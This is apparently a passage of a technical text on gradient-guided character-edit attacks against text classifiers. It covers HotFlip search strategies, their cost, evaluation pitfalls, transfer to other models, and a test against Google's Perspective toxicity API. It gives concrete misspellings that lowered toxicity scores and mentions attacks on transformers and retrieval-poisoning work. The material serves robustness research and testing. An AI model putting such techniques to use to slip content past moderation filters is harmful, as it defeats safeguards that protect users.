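Ebrahimi's dissertation compares two attacks on a news classifier, using sentences that average 44 characters and an alphabet of 80. One attack computed the true loss of every flip, and the other ranked flips by the gradient. A single flip fooled the classifier on 59% of the sentences when chosen by true loss and on 34% when chosen by gradient. So for at least a quarter of the sentences, one flip could have fooled the classifier, but the gradient ranking didn't put it first. However, checking every flip in a sentence of that length takes about 3,500 forward passes. Where one flip was enough, the exact attack took 10.3 seconds on average, and the gradient-based one took 0.11. On their conference poster, Ebrahimi and colleagues say that using gradients requires about one extra flip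 per text.

Cardoso and colleagues ran a more detailed test on a newer kind of model, Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. They wanted to find texts that strongly activate chosen internal features of the model. For 50 such features, they took prompts from earlier searches and tried replacing single tokens. Half of the replacements came from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores, and half from tokens to which the model gave a high probability at that position.

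The gradient sorted the vocabulary only roughly. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better gradient scores helped more often. Within the top 1,024, a better score hardly made a replacement more likely to help, although the replacements that helped most did cluster near the top. Among the tokens to which the model gave high probability, many good replacements had mediocre gradient scores, and some had very bad ones. Those at the very bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting.

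This may not carry over to letters, because replacing a whole token usually changes a text more than replacing a letter. Cardoso and colleagues were also raising an internal activation, which may respond to only a handful of tokens. Still, both their result and Ebrahimi's suggest using the gradient to shortlist edits and, where time allows, computing the true loss for each.

### Where the error comes from

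Even a single flip is a long step for a linear estimate. It moves the one-hot input a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, and the attacker can't make that distance smaller. A flip can also greatly change the network's representation of a word. After HotFlip changed "local" to "loral", the classifier's representation of the word was closer to its representations of "moral" and "coral" than to its representation of "local".

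Over such a distance, the slope can change a lot. In the toy example, the slope towards "tata" is 16 at the start of the step and 48 at the end. Their average, 32, is exactly the true change because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, finding the exact change requires averaging the slope over the whole path from the old letter to the new one. Each flip has its own path and needs its own backward passes, which removes the advantage of scoring every flip from one gradient.

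Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, encountered this problem with a network that takes RNA sequences as input, which have a four-letter alphabet. They found the effects of single-letter mutations hard to approximate efficiently, but had more success with a variant of integrated gradients, a technique that averages gradients along a path between two inputs. Its estimates correlated strongly with the measured effects of synonymous mutations, which leave the encoded protein unchanged.

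In a review mostly about images, Ebrahimi mentions a report that adding second derivatives to the estimate does little to strengthen an attack. Steps are short in image attacks, so this may not hold for text.

The shape of the logarithmic loss adds another error. Suppose a two-class classifier assigns the right answer a probability of 99.6%, and an edit lowers the log-odds of that answer by 10, enough to make the wrong answer almost certain. The loss is nearly flat before the edit, rising by only 0.004 for each unit of log-odds lost, so the estimated rise is 0.04, while the true rise is about 4.5. For this classifier, the flatness shrinks all the scores for a text by the same factor and doesn't change their order. But a translation model has a separate loss for every output word, so an edit that ruins a high-probability word can score lower than one that slightly disturbs a low-probability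 word. This may explain part of the narrow spread in the German test and some of the disorder.

Max pooling passes the gradient only to the window with the highest value, so the gradient can underestimate or overestimate a flip's effect. Suppose one filter of the CharCNN-LSTM gives 0.50 at its best window in a word and 0.48 at the next best. A flip that touches only the second window and lifts it to 0.90 raises the filter's output by 0.40, but its estimated effect through this filter is zero. If a different flip lowers only the best window, to −0.30, that window's value falls by 0.80 but the filter's output falls by only 0.02, because the second window now has the highest value. A tester may therefore overlook a letter that would activate a filter, and overrate the effect of removing a letter when another part of the word activates the filter almost as strongly.

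Each score assumes that the rest of the text stays the same. In the toy example, the flips to "tata" and "dtta" raise the loss by 32 and 28, but making both gives "ttta", which raises it by 76 rather than 60. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum. Swapping the middle letters of "data" combines a flip that raises the loss by 28 with one that lowers it by 8, but the result, "dtaa", raises it by 12 rather than 20. An attacker who makes several edits can limit this error by computing a new gradient after each one.

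An insertion consists of several simultaneous flips, and the gradient estimate ignores how they interact. Insertions may be especially hard to estimate in a CharCNN-LSTM. When an "x" is inserted before "markets", the formula adds up the estimated effects of eight replacements, treating each as if the rest of the word were unchanged. But most of the letter sequence stays the same and only shifts by one slot, and max pooling discards position. Only the filter windows that contain the "x" have new contents, so the true effect is fairly local, while the estimate adds slopes from every slot between the "x" and the end of the word.

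### Why the calculation fails for subword models

All of these formulas need a one-hot vector for each character, which a subword model doesn't have. Its tokenizer splits the text into pieces before the network runs, and the network looks up one embedding per piece. Backpropagation can give a slope for every piece in the vocabulary, but not for individual characters. An attacker can therefore still score the replacement of one piece by another, as the attacks on language models do, but can't score character edits this way.

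Changing a letter can move the boundaries between subword pieces, so the edit can't always be scored as one piece replacing another. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) give the example of "boston", which their tokenizer keeps whole, and "bosfon", which it splits into "bo", "sf" and "on". The formula $(W_b - W_a)\cdot g_j$ compares an old and a new embedding in the same position. Here three embeddings replace one, and everything after the word moves two positions along. An attacker could write this as a series of replacements, as HotFlip does with insertions, but the series would extend to the end of the text instead of the end of the word.

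Liu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the cuts in advance. They pick the words with the largest gradients and split each into at least three pieces, even if the tokenizer would have left it whole. They keep the first and last pieces and search for replacements for those in between. In one example, the pieces are "da", "ll" and "as", and the digits "11" can replace "ll". During the search, the middle slot holds a weighted mixture of all the pieces in the list. The attacker adjusts the weights by gradient descent, then draws a real piece from the mixture. Penalties favour pieces that look like the original and have the same length, so the result resembles a small spelling change.

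This restores a usable gradient, but the victim's tokenizer has to split the finished word again and may do so in different places. If it does, the model receives pieces that the attacker never tested. Liu and colleagues make the first and last pieces as long as possible because long pieces are less likely to merge with their neighbours. The search also takes up to 300 rounds of gradient descent per sentence, whereas HotFlip scores all its flips after one backward pass. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give up the gradient and measure the true loss after each candidate edit, which works with any tokenizer.

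## Searching for combinations of edits

A single flip was enough for "mooP", but most texts need several edits before the classifier gives a wrong answer. With a 200-character story, a 70-character alphabet and a budget of 20 flips, the count in Ebrahimi's dissertation comes to

$$\binom{200}{20}\cdot 70^{20} \approx 10^{64}$$

combinations. Even pairs of flips number about 95 million. Nobody can try them all, so an attacker has to settle for a search that finds a good combination without any guarantee that it is the best. The usual procedures differ in how often they recompute the gradient and in how many partly edited texts they keep.

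### One-shot, greedy and beam search

A one-shot attack computes the gradient once and makes all its edits together. HotFlip's version works like this:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the original text.
2. Score every allowed flip.
3. Sort the scores and make the top $r$ flips at once, where $r$ is the budget.

For translation models, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the overall ranking with a separate choice in each word:

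1. Run the model forward and backward on the original text.
2. In each word, find the edit with the highest score.
3. Make all of these edits at once.

The budget is then the number of words. This version is faster because it needs no sorting across the whole text. It also spreads the edits out. The first version can put several flips into one word, and the later ones may add little once the first has made the word unrecognisable to the model. Several flips in one word can also break the rule against known words. For example, "wisd" and "winh" are both unknown, so each flip of "wind" is allowed, but together they make "wish". A tester therefore has to check the finished word as well as each flip.

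One-shot attacks are useful for generating many altered texts when these don't have to be the best possible, so Ebrahimi and colleagues use them for adversarial training. Withstanding these attacks is weak evidence that a model is robust, because the scores don't account for how the edits affect each other.

A greedy search makes one edit at a time and computes a new gradient after each:

1. Run the model forward on the current text. Stop if the attack has succeeded or the budget is used up.
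2. Run the model backward and score every allowed edit.
3. Make the edit with the highest score and return to step 1.

The forward pass here both tests the last edit and prepares the next gradient. A greedy search is limited because it commits to each choice. In the last section's toy example, a greedy attacker allowed one flip ends up with "dtta", although "tata" does more damage.

Beam search over edits keeps several candidates:

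1. Start with a beam that contains only the original text.
2. Run the model forward on every text in the beam. Stop if one of them succeeds or the budget is used up.
3. Run the model backward on each text and score every allowed edit of it.
4. Rank all the resulting texts together, keep the best $b$ as the new beam, and return to step 2.

The number $b$ is the beam width, and a greedy search is a beam search of width 1. With a width of 2, the attacker keeps both "dtta" and "tata", and the next forward pass shows that "tata" has the higher loss. The same edits can often be made in a different order, so the same text can appear in the ranking more than once and take up extra places in the beam unless the program removes the duplicates.

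Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search of width 10 against the news classifier. Against translation models, they used a greedy search to remove a chosen word from the translation and a beam search of width 5 for the harder task of replacing it with another chosen word.

How much does a wider beam help? Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared search procedures under identical rules, using attacks that replace words with related words. Their main target was BERT, a subword model from 2018. On Yelp reviews, with replacements from the WordNet dictionary, the attacks made BERT misjudge the following shares of reviews:

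| Beam width | Success rate | Model queries per review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| 4 | 65.9% | 5,033 |
| 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 |

Widening the beam from 1 to 8 gained about four percentage points but took six and a half times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for short texts when time allows. For long texts, or when time is short, they recommend ranking the words by importance and editing them in that order.

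Yoo and colleagues' reason for avoiding beams on long texts mostly disappears when the attacker has gradients. Without gradients, a longer text means more candidates to test at every step and usually more steps, so the number of queries grows with the square of the length. One backward pass, by contrast, estimates the effect of every candidate in a text of any length. Yoo and colleagues measured these effects directly. A gradient-guided attacker may gain more from a wide beam than they did, because keeping extra texts also guards against wrong estimates.

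### Two ways of ranking a beam

In step 4, the attacker has to compare texts that come from different parents. Write $x_0$ for the original text, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the texts after one and two edits, and $\hat\Delta(c \mid x)$ for the first-order estimate of what edit $c$ does to text $x$. The HotFlip paper ranks a sequence of three edits by the sum of the estimates along the path:

$$\hat\Delta(c_1 \mid x_0) + \hat\Delta(c_2 \mid x_1) + \hat\Delta(c_3 \mid x_2).$$

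The translation paper uses the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit:

$$J(x_2) + \hat\Delta(c_3 \mid x_2).$$

The true loss $J(x_2)$ equals the original loss plus the true effects of the first two edits. The original loss is the same for every candidate, so the only real difference is that the second rule uses the true effects of past edits instead of estimates. Using the true effects takes no extra computation, because the attacker has already computed $J(x_2)$ in the forward pass.

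In a greedy search, the two rules always agree because all candidates share the same parent. They also agree on the first step of a beam search. The toy example, which uses a beam of width 2 and only flips, shows how they can differ on the second step.

In the first step, both rules keep "dtta", with an estimated rise of 20, and "tata", with an estimated rise of 16. The forward passes then give their true losses, 41 and 45. The new gradients with respect to $h$ are (8, 10) for "dtta" and (12, 6) for "tata", and the first two slots again receive double. Changing the first letter of "dtta" to "t", for example, scores $(W_t - W_d)\cdot(16, 20) = 32$. These are the four best candidates:

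| New text | Parent | Estimate for this flip | Sum of estimates | True loss so far + estimate | True loss of new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ttta | dtta | +32 | 52 | 73 | 89 |
| ttta | tata | +36 | 52 | 81 | 89 |
| dttt | dtta | +18 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| tatt | tata | +18 | 34 | 63 | 65 |

After the duplicate is removed, both rules rank "ttta" first. For second place, the sum of estimates selects "dttt", while the other rule selects "tatt", which does more damage. The sum of estimates selects the less damaging text because it still uses the estimated rise of 16 for the flip to "tata", although the forward pass has shown a rise of 32. Both beams contain "ttta", the most harmful text, so the difference doesn't matter in this small example. In a long text with many close candidates, it could cause an attacker to discard the best path.

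Ebrahimi and colleagues say that the second rule worked better for them, but they give no figures. It isn't entirely clear which rule produced the HotFlip results, because the HotFlip paper gives the first rule, while the chapter of Ebrahimi's dissertation based on it gives the second.

Later work uses the name "HotFlip" even more loosely. The beam search in TextAttack, a software library for attacking text models, ranks candidates by a third rule, the model's true output. The library's ready-made "HotFlip" attack changes at most two words and, according to its code comments, reproduces only a short word-level experiment from the HotFlip paper. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) uses "HotFlip" to mean picking a position at random and then testing the replacements that the gradient favours there. Comparing published HotFlip numbers therefore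 requires checking which search produced them.

### What the searches cost

For a budget of $r$ edits and a beam of width $b$, the gradient-guided beam search needs about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. An exact search, which runs the model on every candidate flip, needs about $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet. With 200 characters, 70 symbols, a width of 10 and 20 edits, this gives:

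| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy, by gradient | 20 | 20 |
| Beam, by gradient | 200 | 200 |
| Greedy, exact | 280,000 | 0 |
| Beam, exact | 2,800,000 | 0 |

The figures leave out the final check of the finished texts and are slightly too high for the beams, which start from a single text. Most searches stop well before they use up the budget. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, the gradient-guided beam takes as long as 600 forward passes, and the exact beam takes over 4,000 times as long as the gradient-guided one.

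The measured advantage was smaller. In the comparison on short news sentences described earlier, Ebrahimi gave the exact search a beam of width 5. He gave the gradient-guided search, which examines fewer candidates, a width of 10. Both searches fooled the classifier on every sentence:

| Flips needed | Exact: share of sentences | Exact: average time | Gradient: share of sentences | Gradient: average time |
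|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 10.3 s | 34% | 0.11 s |
| 2 | 29% | 70.2 s | 29% | 0.93 s |
| 3 or more | 12% | 705 s | 37% | 2.7 s |

On average, the gradient-guided search was about 90 times faster than the exact search, while the pass counts imply a speedup in the thousands. The measured speedup was smaller partly because the gradient-guided search used a beam twice as wide and needed more steps, and partly because the sentences were short, with about 3,500 possible flips rather than 14,000. Graphics processors probably also reduced the speedup, since they can run many forward passes in parallel, which helps the exact search most.

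When Ebrahimi cut the width of the gradient-guided beam from 10 to 5, the search failed on a few sentences, but its speed advantage rose to 400 times. Halving the width should only about double the speed. If the average leaves out the failed sentences, which were probably the slowest, that would explain some of the remaining speedup.

A tester with a few dozen short texts can run the exact search and get smaller edits. The search quickly becomes impractical for thousands of texts or for stories of several hundred characters, since a hard sentence of 44 characters took almost twelve minutes.

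### Shortlisting by gradient, then checking

There is a useful middle course, which is to let the gradient propose edits and let the model's true output decide among them. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, call their version HotFlip+. They attacked a character-level classifier that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, and wanted toxic comments to score below 0.5. The procedure is:

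1. Start with a beam that contains the original comment and its toxicity score.
2. Take the text in the beam with the lowest toxicity. If it scores below 0.5, stop.
3. For each text in the beam, estimate the effect of every flip from the gradient.
4. Skip any flip whose estimate is no better than the weakest estimate already in the new beam.
5. Run the classifier on each remaining candidate. Add the candidate to the new beam if its true toxicity is lower than that of the most toxic text there.
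6. Return to step 2 with the new beam.

The beam width is only 3. HotFlip+ needed fewer flips than a plain beam search of width 10 but took almost three times as long per comment.

Step 4 makes the number of forward passes hard to predict, because the threshold rises as better estimates enter the beam. The program skips nearly all other candidates if it processes the highest estimates first, but runs the classifier far more often if it processes them last. The published pseudocode doesn't specify the order. A shortlist of fixed length is simpler. With the 100 best flips of each text, the 200-character example would need about 20,000 forward passes to check the candidates, which is a hundred times as many as the plain beam needs but only 1/140 as many as the exact search.

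Even a short list can correct many of the gradient's errors. Of the eight flips of "data", a shortlist of two contains "dtta" and "tata", and checking both finds the better one. Su and colleagues measured this for whole tokens, in an attack that plants misleading passages in a search system. The best replacement was the gradient's first choice only 9% of the time, but it was among the first ten 58% of the time. Many later token-level attacks and prompt searches also check a shortlist, including *AutoPrompt* (2020), which was used to find words that draw facts out of a language model.

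An attacker without usable gradients can build the shortlist from forward passes alone. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put a space at each possible position, either replacing a character or between two characters, and run the model each time. They keep the positions where the space raises the loss most, then test every possible character there. For 200 characters, the first stage takes 401 forward passes. If they kept 20 positions, the second would take about 1,400, compared with about 28,000 for testing every possible one-character edit. They repeat both stages after each edit, so they choose each new set of positions with the earlier edits in place.

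On AG's News, this attack fooled BERT on 98.5% of the stories, with 3.7 edits on average. A faster version took about a third of the time and fooled it on 95.9%, but needed 4.9 edits. The faster version's weakness is clearer in the number of edits than in the success rate, so a tester who reports only the success rate under a generous budget could miss it.

### Signs of a weak search

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the search was poor. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, could tell these apart because they allowed so few edits that they could try them all. Their classifiers judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The attacker could replace up to three characters with neighbours on the keyboard. One model had ordinary training, and the other had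 adversarial training against HotFlip:

| Training | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy when every combination is tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |

HotFlip caused about 62% of the possible loss in accuracy on the ordinary model but only 8% on the adversarially trained one, so a tester relying on HotFlip would have thought the second model almost immune. Some of the attacks it missed were very simple, such as changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which reversed the model's prediction. The main text of the paper doesn't specify whether this version of HotFlip was one-shot, greedy or a beam search, so a better search might have closed part of the gap.

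Most testers can't try every combination of edits, but they can check for signs that their search missed successful ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide written mainly for image models, recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. In a text attack, each step usually uses up an edit, so the closest equivalent is to keep the edit budget fixed and double the beam width or the shortlist. If the success rate rises, the search was too narrow, and the earlier rate understates the model's weakness.

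A success rate that has levelled off suggests, but doesn't prove, that the search found everything. In the Yelp test, doubling the beam from 4 to 8 gained only 1.4 percentage points, reaching 67.3%. Under the same rules, particle swarm optimisation, which changes 60 versions of a text in parallel and mixes the successful ones, reached 74.9%. That gap was unusually large. Across nearly all their tests, Yoo and colleagues found an average advantage of only 1.2% for the swarm, which used over six times as many queries. A different kind of search is therefore worth running on at least a sample of texts.

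Another warning sign is a crude attack that beats a more careful one. Greedy search should do at least as well as one-shot, and gradient-guided edits should do better than random ones. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' one-shot attacks on translation, which swapped two letters in every word it could, random swaps lowered the German-to-English BLEU score to 4.74, but swaps chosen by gradient lowered it only to 4.94. Both scores are so low that the difference may be noise, but the result gives no sign that the gradient helped to choose the swaps.

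A larger budget should never lower the success rate of a greedy or beam search that stops at its first success, because the search still passes through every text it would reach with a smaller budget. A drop therefore points to a programming error. One-shot attacks can do worse with a larger budget because they make all $r$ edits even when fewer would succeed, and the extra edits can undo the effect of the others.

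The guide also advises comparing attacks text by text. Two searches with the same success rate may fail on different texts, and the best attack on each text limits how robust the model is. If a random or gradient-free attack often succeeds where the gradient-guided one fails, the gradient is probably misleading.

An exact check is often possible for small budgets. Testing all single flips of a 200-character story takes 13,800 forward passes, which is manageable for a sample of stories. Restricting the allowed edits reduces the number of passes, but it still grows quickly with the budget. With only keyboard-neighbour typos allowed, the longest search in Huang and colleagues' film-review test took 206 passes for one typo, 21,116 for up to two and 1.4 million for up to three, which is too many for an exact check to be practical.

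## Attacking a classifier and reading the results

In their main experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked the CharCNN-LSTM news classifier trained on AG's News. They used 760 stories, a tenth of the test set, and followed the rules given earlier, with a beam width of 10 and a budget of 10% of each story's characters. The classifier was strong for 2017. It mislabelled 8.27% of the unedited test set, a lower error rate than that of a very deep convolutional network that held records on some benchmarks.

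### How often the attack worked

Ebrahimi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier predicted a wrong class with a required confidence, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9. Even at 0.9, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the stories. The average of 4.18% of characters changed, mentioned earlier, applies at 0.5. Ebrahimi reports in his dissertation that the average was 5.28% at 0.9, a difference of about two edits in a 200-character story.

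About 30% of the successful texts contained just one or two edits. One of these is a story about a magazine naming the baseball player Barry Bonds player of the year, and it mentions the San Francisco Giants, 232 walks and 700 career homers. Changing the magazine's name in the last line from "The Sporting News" to "The Sporping Ne.s" was enough to make the classifier stop labeling the story Sports, although the headline still spelled the name correctly. The classifier computes its answer from the hidden state after the last word, so words near the end may carry extra weight.

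A greedy search did worse than the beam search, especially when the required confidence was high. Key\*, a much weaker attack, makes random changes without using a gradient and queries the classifier to see whether they worked. It is named after Belinkov and Bisk's keyboard noise, but it can replace a letter with any character of the alphabet, not just a neighbouring key. In the dissertation, random changes succeeded on only 2.7% of the stories at 0.5 confidence, with as many edits as the gradient-guided attack made.

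Nearly all of that gap came from the gradient rather than the beam search, which gives the attacker ten texts to try at each step. When Ebrahimi kept the beam search but replaced the gradient with random numbers, the success rate rose only to 6.2%. The low success rates for random edits also mean that this classifier handled accidental typos well, so a tester who tried only random edits would have called it robust.

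### What a bare success rate leaves out

With four classes, a classifier can choose a class with little more than 25% confidence. In the Soweto sentence, changing "township" to "townshiq" lowered the confidence in World from 57% to 52% and left the label unchanged. A slightly more harmful letter might have changed the label by a narrow margin. If any wrong label counts as a success, that result would count as much as the "mooP" edit, which produced Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. The difference matters wherever people act only on confident answers and check the doubtful ones by hand.

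The number of edits matters just as much, because an attacker who may change every letter can always succeed. Over 90% success at 0.9 confidence is a serious result because the attack changed only about one character in nineteen. If it had changed half the characters, the same success rate would be little evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

The success rate also depends on which texts are counted. The classifier was wrong about 8.27% of the stories before any edits. If those had counted as successes, random edits would probably have scored well above 2.7%, so that figure almost certainly excludes them. The HotFlip paper also reports a 98.16% success rate from a separate test on all 7,600 stories, which used only flips and required no minimum confidence. This rate is higher than the main result partly because the goal was easier.

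### Flips, insertions and deletions compared

In the main experiment, the attacker chose a flip about 80% of the time, and a deletion twice as often as an insertion. That alone doesn't prove that flips do the most damage, because HotFlip's division by vector length favours single flips. A comparison in the dissertation avoids most of this problem. Ebrahimi attacked stories of up to 25 words with one kind of edit at a time:

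| Edit allowed | Average number of edits | Correct labels made wrong | Wrong labels made correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 3.64 | 99.39% | 15.62% |
| Insertion | 3.95 | 82.92% | 40.10% |
| Deletion | 4.69 | 79.26% | 32.81% |

Flips worked most often and needed the fewest edits. Deletions are at a disadvantage because a 200-character story allows 13,800 flips but only 200 deletions. Insertions offer about as many choices as flips, so they must do worse for another reason. That reason may be the first-order estimate, which is probably less accurate for insertions.

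The last column covers stories that the classifier had mislabelled from the start. An attacker who doesn't know the correct labels can only push the classifier away from its current answer, which sometimes pushes it towards the right one. Flips did this least often, at 15.62%, which Ebrahimi counts as a further advantage. He doesn't explain the result, and the rate is oddly low, since switching to one of the other three classes at random would hit the correct one a third of the time.

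Both kinds of change affect accuracy under attack, which is often the more useful number for someone running a classifier. If the classifier mislabeled 8.27% of these short stories before the attack, as it did in the full test set, its accuracy would fall from about 92% to 2% with flips, 19% with insertions and 22% with deletions.

### Trying the edits on a second classifier

An attacker without access to a classifier can attack a similar one and hope that the edits transfer, meaning that texts made to fool one model also fool another. Ebrahimi tested this on a plain CharCNN, which Zhang, Zhao and LeCun designed in 2015. Like the CharCNN-LSTM, it applies filters to characters, but it reads the text without separating the words. It alternates convolution and max-pooling layers instead of using an LSTM.

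He gave this second classifier texts whose flips had fooled the first one. For comparison, he made the same number of random flips:

| Text given to the plain CharCNN | Share misclassified |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.07% |
| Random flips | 9.63% |
| Flips that fooled the CharCNN-LSTM | 12.20% |

The flips worked on nearly every story against the first model, but when transferred to a second model with a different architecture, they added only about three mistakes per hundred texts. Random flips added roughly half a mistake per hundred. So the first model's gradient carried some information about the second, but very little.

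The few that did transfer tended to alter the words that best indicated the topic. When "BAE Systems", the name of a British arms company, became "mAE Systems" in a story about a fraud investigation, the second classifier chose Sci/Tech. It labeled a football story World after "Bears" became "BearJ" and "quarterback" became "quarterhack". Any classifier that relies on such words will do worse without them, whereas a letter that strongly activates one model's filters may have no effect on another's. Texts that the first model misclassified with high confidence might have transferred better, but Ebrahimi doesn't break the result down by confidence.

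### A network that imitates the attack

Gil and colleagues trained a second network to predict which flip HotFlip would choose, aiming to attack a model without computing its gradients. They began with the toxicity classifier from their HotFlip+ test, which they had trained on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. People had labelled 9.5% of the comments toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful. The classifier reads characters with gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and combines their outputs by attention. Given one toxic and one harmless comment, it scores the toxic one higher 96.5% of the time.

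Gil and colleagues then ran HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in the training set and recorded every step. Each step became a training example, with the text before the flip as the input and the chosen position and new character as the correct answer. DistFlip, the network trained to imitate these steps, reads a comment in both directions with an LSTM. One output picks the position to change, and the other picks one of 96 characters to put there. DistFlip then reads the changed comment and picks the next flip. They trained one version on the steps of a beam search of width 5, one on those of a beam search of width 10, and one on those of the slower HotFlip+.

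As before, an attack succeeded once a toxic comment scored below 0.5:

| Attack | Average flips | Average flips without the hardest 15% | Time per comment (DistFlip+ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, width 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
| HotFlip, width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| DistFlip-5 | 8.6 | 2.30 | 1.7 |
| DistFlip-10 | 7.5 | 2.27 | 1.48 |
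| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | not given |
| Random letter where attention is highest | 70.6 | 36.09 | not given |

A beam of width 5 helped a lot with unusual texts but very little with ordinary ones. Across all comments (first column), it needed on average only a third as many flips as a greedy search. Without the hardest 15%, which are comments made up mostly of repeated profanities, the two searches are almost level (second column). The two averages imply that the greedy search needed about 79 flips on each of those hard comments, while the beam search needed about 18.

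Using the classifier's attention to choose the position and then picking the new letter at random took more flips than choosing both at random. The attack may have kept returning to the same few positions, but Gil and colleagues don't explain the result.

DistFlip+ is 19 times as fast as HotFlip with a beam of width 5 and 39 times as fast as with a beam of width 10. It takes 12 milliseconds per flip on a graphics card of the time, so an average attack takes about 0.06 seconds, compared with 1.2 and 2.3 seconds for the two beam searches. On ordinary comments, it also needed fewer flips than the plain beam searches, presumably because it had learned from HotFlip+'s better choices.

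The speed-up doesn't include the time needed to prepare the imitator. DistFlip+ was trained on 46,000 flips, which HotFlip+ would have needed roughly 26 hours to produce at about two seconds per flip. Preparing an imitator makes sense for someone who has many thousands of comments to attack or who can't access the target model's gradients.

### The test on Google's Perspective API

Gil and colleagues tried DistFlip+ on such a model, the Perspective API. This free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. They chose 136 toxic comments at random and edited each until their own classifier's score dropped below 0.5, which took 5.0 flips on average. Perspective gave the original comments an average score of 0.9 and the edited ones 0.67.

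The researchers treated scores above 0.7 as toxic, those below 0.3 as non-toxic and those in between as uncertain. About 57 comments, or 42%, lost the label "toxic". Some of these may only have dropped from just above 0.7 to just below it, and the paper doesn't report how many became non-toxic. The published examples show larger drops than the average. For instance, "This article sucks" went from 0.93 to 0.22 when "sucks" became "xuxks".

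The edits transferred far better than those in the news test, possibly because moving a comment to "uncertain" is easier than moving a story to a wrong class. Another possible reason is that a comment's toxicity often depends on one or two words, and misspelling those should weaken any classifier that relies on them. The training comments also came from a contest run by Google's parent company, so Gil and colleagues' classifier may have resembled Perspective more than one trained on other data would. They report no results for random or hand-made misspellings on the same 136 comments, so it's impossible to tell how much imitating HotFlip contributed to the 42%. However, they never checked Perspective's score while editing. An attacker who checked it after every flip could have kept editing the comments that still scored as toxic.

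To test whether the edited comments still read as toxic, Gil and colleagues showed five annotators 150 sentences, a mix of toxic sentences, harmless sentences, and toxic sentences edited by DistFlip-5. No annotator saw both versions of the same sentence. They called 89.8% of the unedited toxic sentences toxic and 87.6% of the edited ones, so the edits did little to hide the toxicity from people. However, the paper doesn't report how often they called harmless sentences toxic, which would show how readily they applied the label. DistFlip-5 also needs more flips than the version used against Perspective, which makes this test slightly harder for readers.

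The API result dates from 2019, and the service has changed since. In 2022, Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, sent four published attacks to Perspective again:

| Edit | Original study: before and after the edit | Edited text in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| "idiot" to "idiiot" | 0.84 to 0.20 | 0.88 |
| "moron" to "mo.ron" | 0.80 to 0.13 | 0.86 |
| "corbyn" with look-alike letters | 0.92 to 0.27 | 0.74 |
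| One letter of a swear word (Gil and colleagues) | 0.79 to 0.07 | 0.55 |

Three of the four examples had stopped working. The fourth still counts as a success by Gil and colleagues' rule, since its score of 0.55 is "uncertain", but the effect is much smaller. Its original scores may be unreliable because Gil and colleagues list the same two for a different comment, possibly through a copying error. Four hand-picked examples are good evidence that the old success rate no longer applies, but they can't establish a new one.

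The service's better English scores in 2022 could have come from a new model or from ordinary retraining. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a new model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, and learns how to group them. They tested it on English comments after replacing letters with look-alikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". Every model got worse as more letters were replaced, but the new one held up better than the existing Perspective model. However, when Jigsaw introduced the new model in December 2021, it was only for ten new languages, and English was to follow at an unspecified later date.

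Outsiders can't settle this. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw retrained the service without providing version numbers or a list of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) had already warned against comparing scores from different dates. According to Hartmann and colleagues, rescoring one widely used set of prompts moved about 10,000 of them from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way.

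Jigsaw will shut down the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to repeat the test after that. Hartmann and colleagues have saved the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but the archive can't be used to score newly edited comments.

### What an attacker can do without the gradient

Random edits are a weak stand-in for a black-box attacker, so comparing HotFlip with them makes the gradient look more necessary than it is. Anyone who can see a classifier's probabilities can try an edit, keep it if the probability of the correct class falls, and try another. The exact search that Ebrahimi compared with HotFlip needs only these probabilities, and it used fewer flips, though it was about 90 times slower. Hiding the parameters therefore mainly slows down an attacker who has enough time and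 unlimited queries.

Some black-box attacks save queries by trying only edits that people actually make. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected over 600,000 misspellings from human writing online, such as "republikan" and "dirrrty". Their attack ranks the words of a text by importance to the classifier, then replaces each in turn with the collected misspelling that most lowers the probability of the correct label, until the predicted label changes. It uses only misspellings that sound like the original word and are within a Levenshtein distance of 1.

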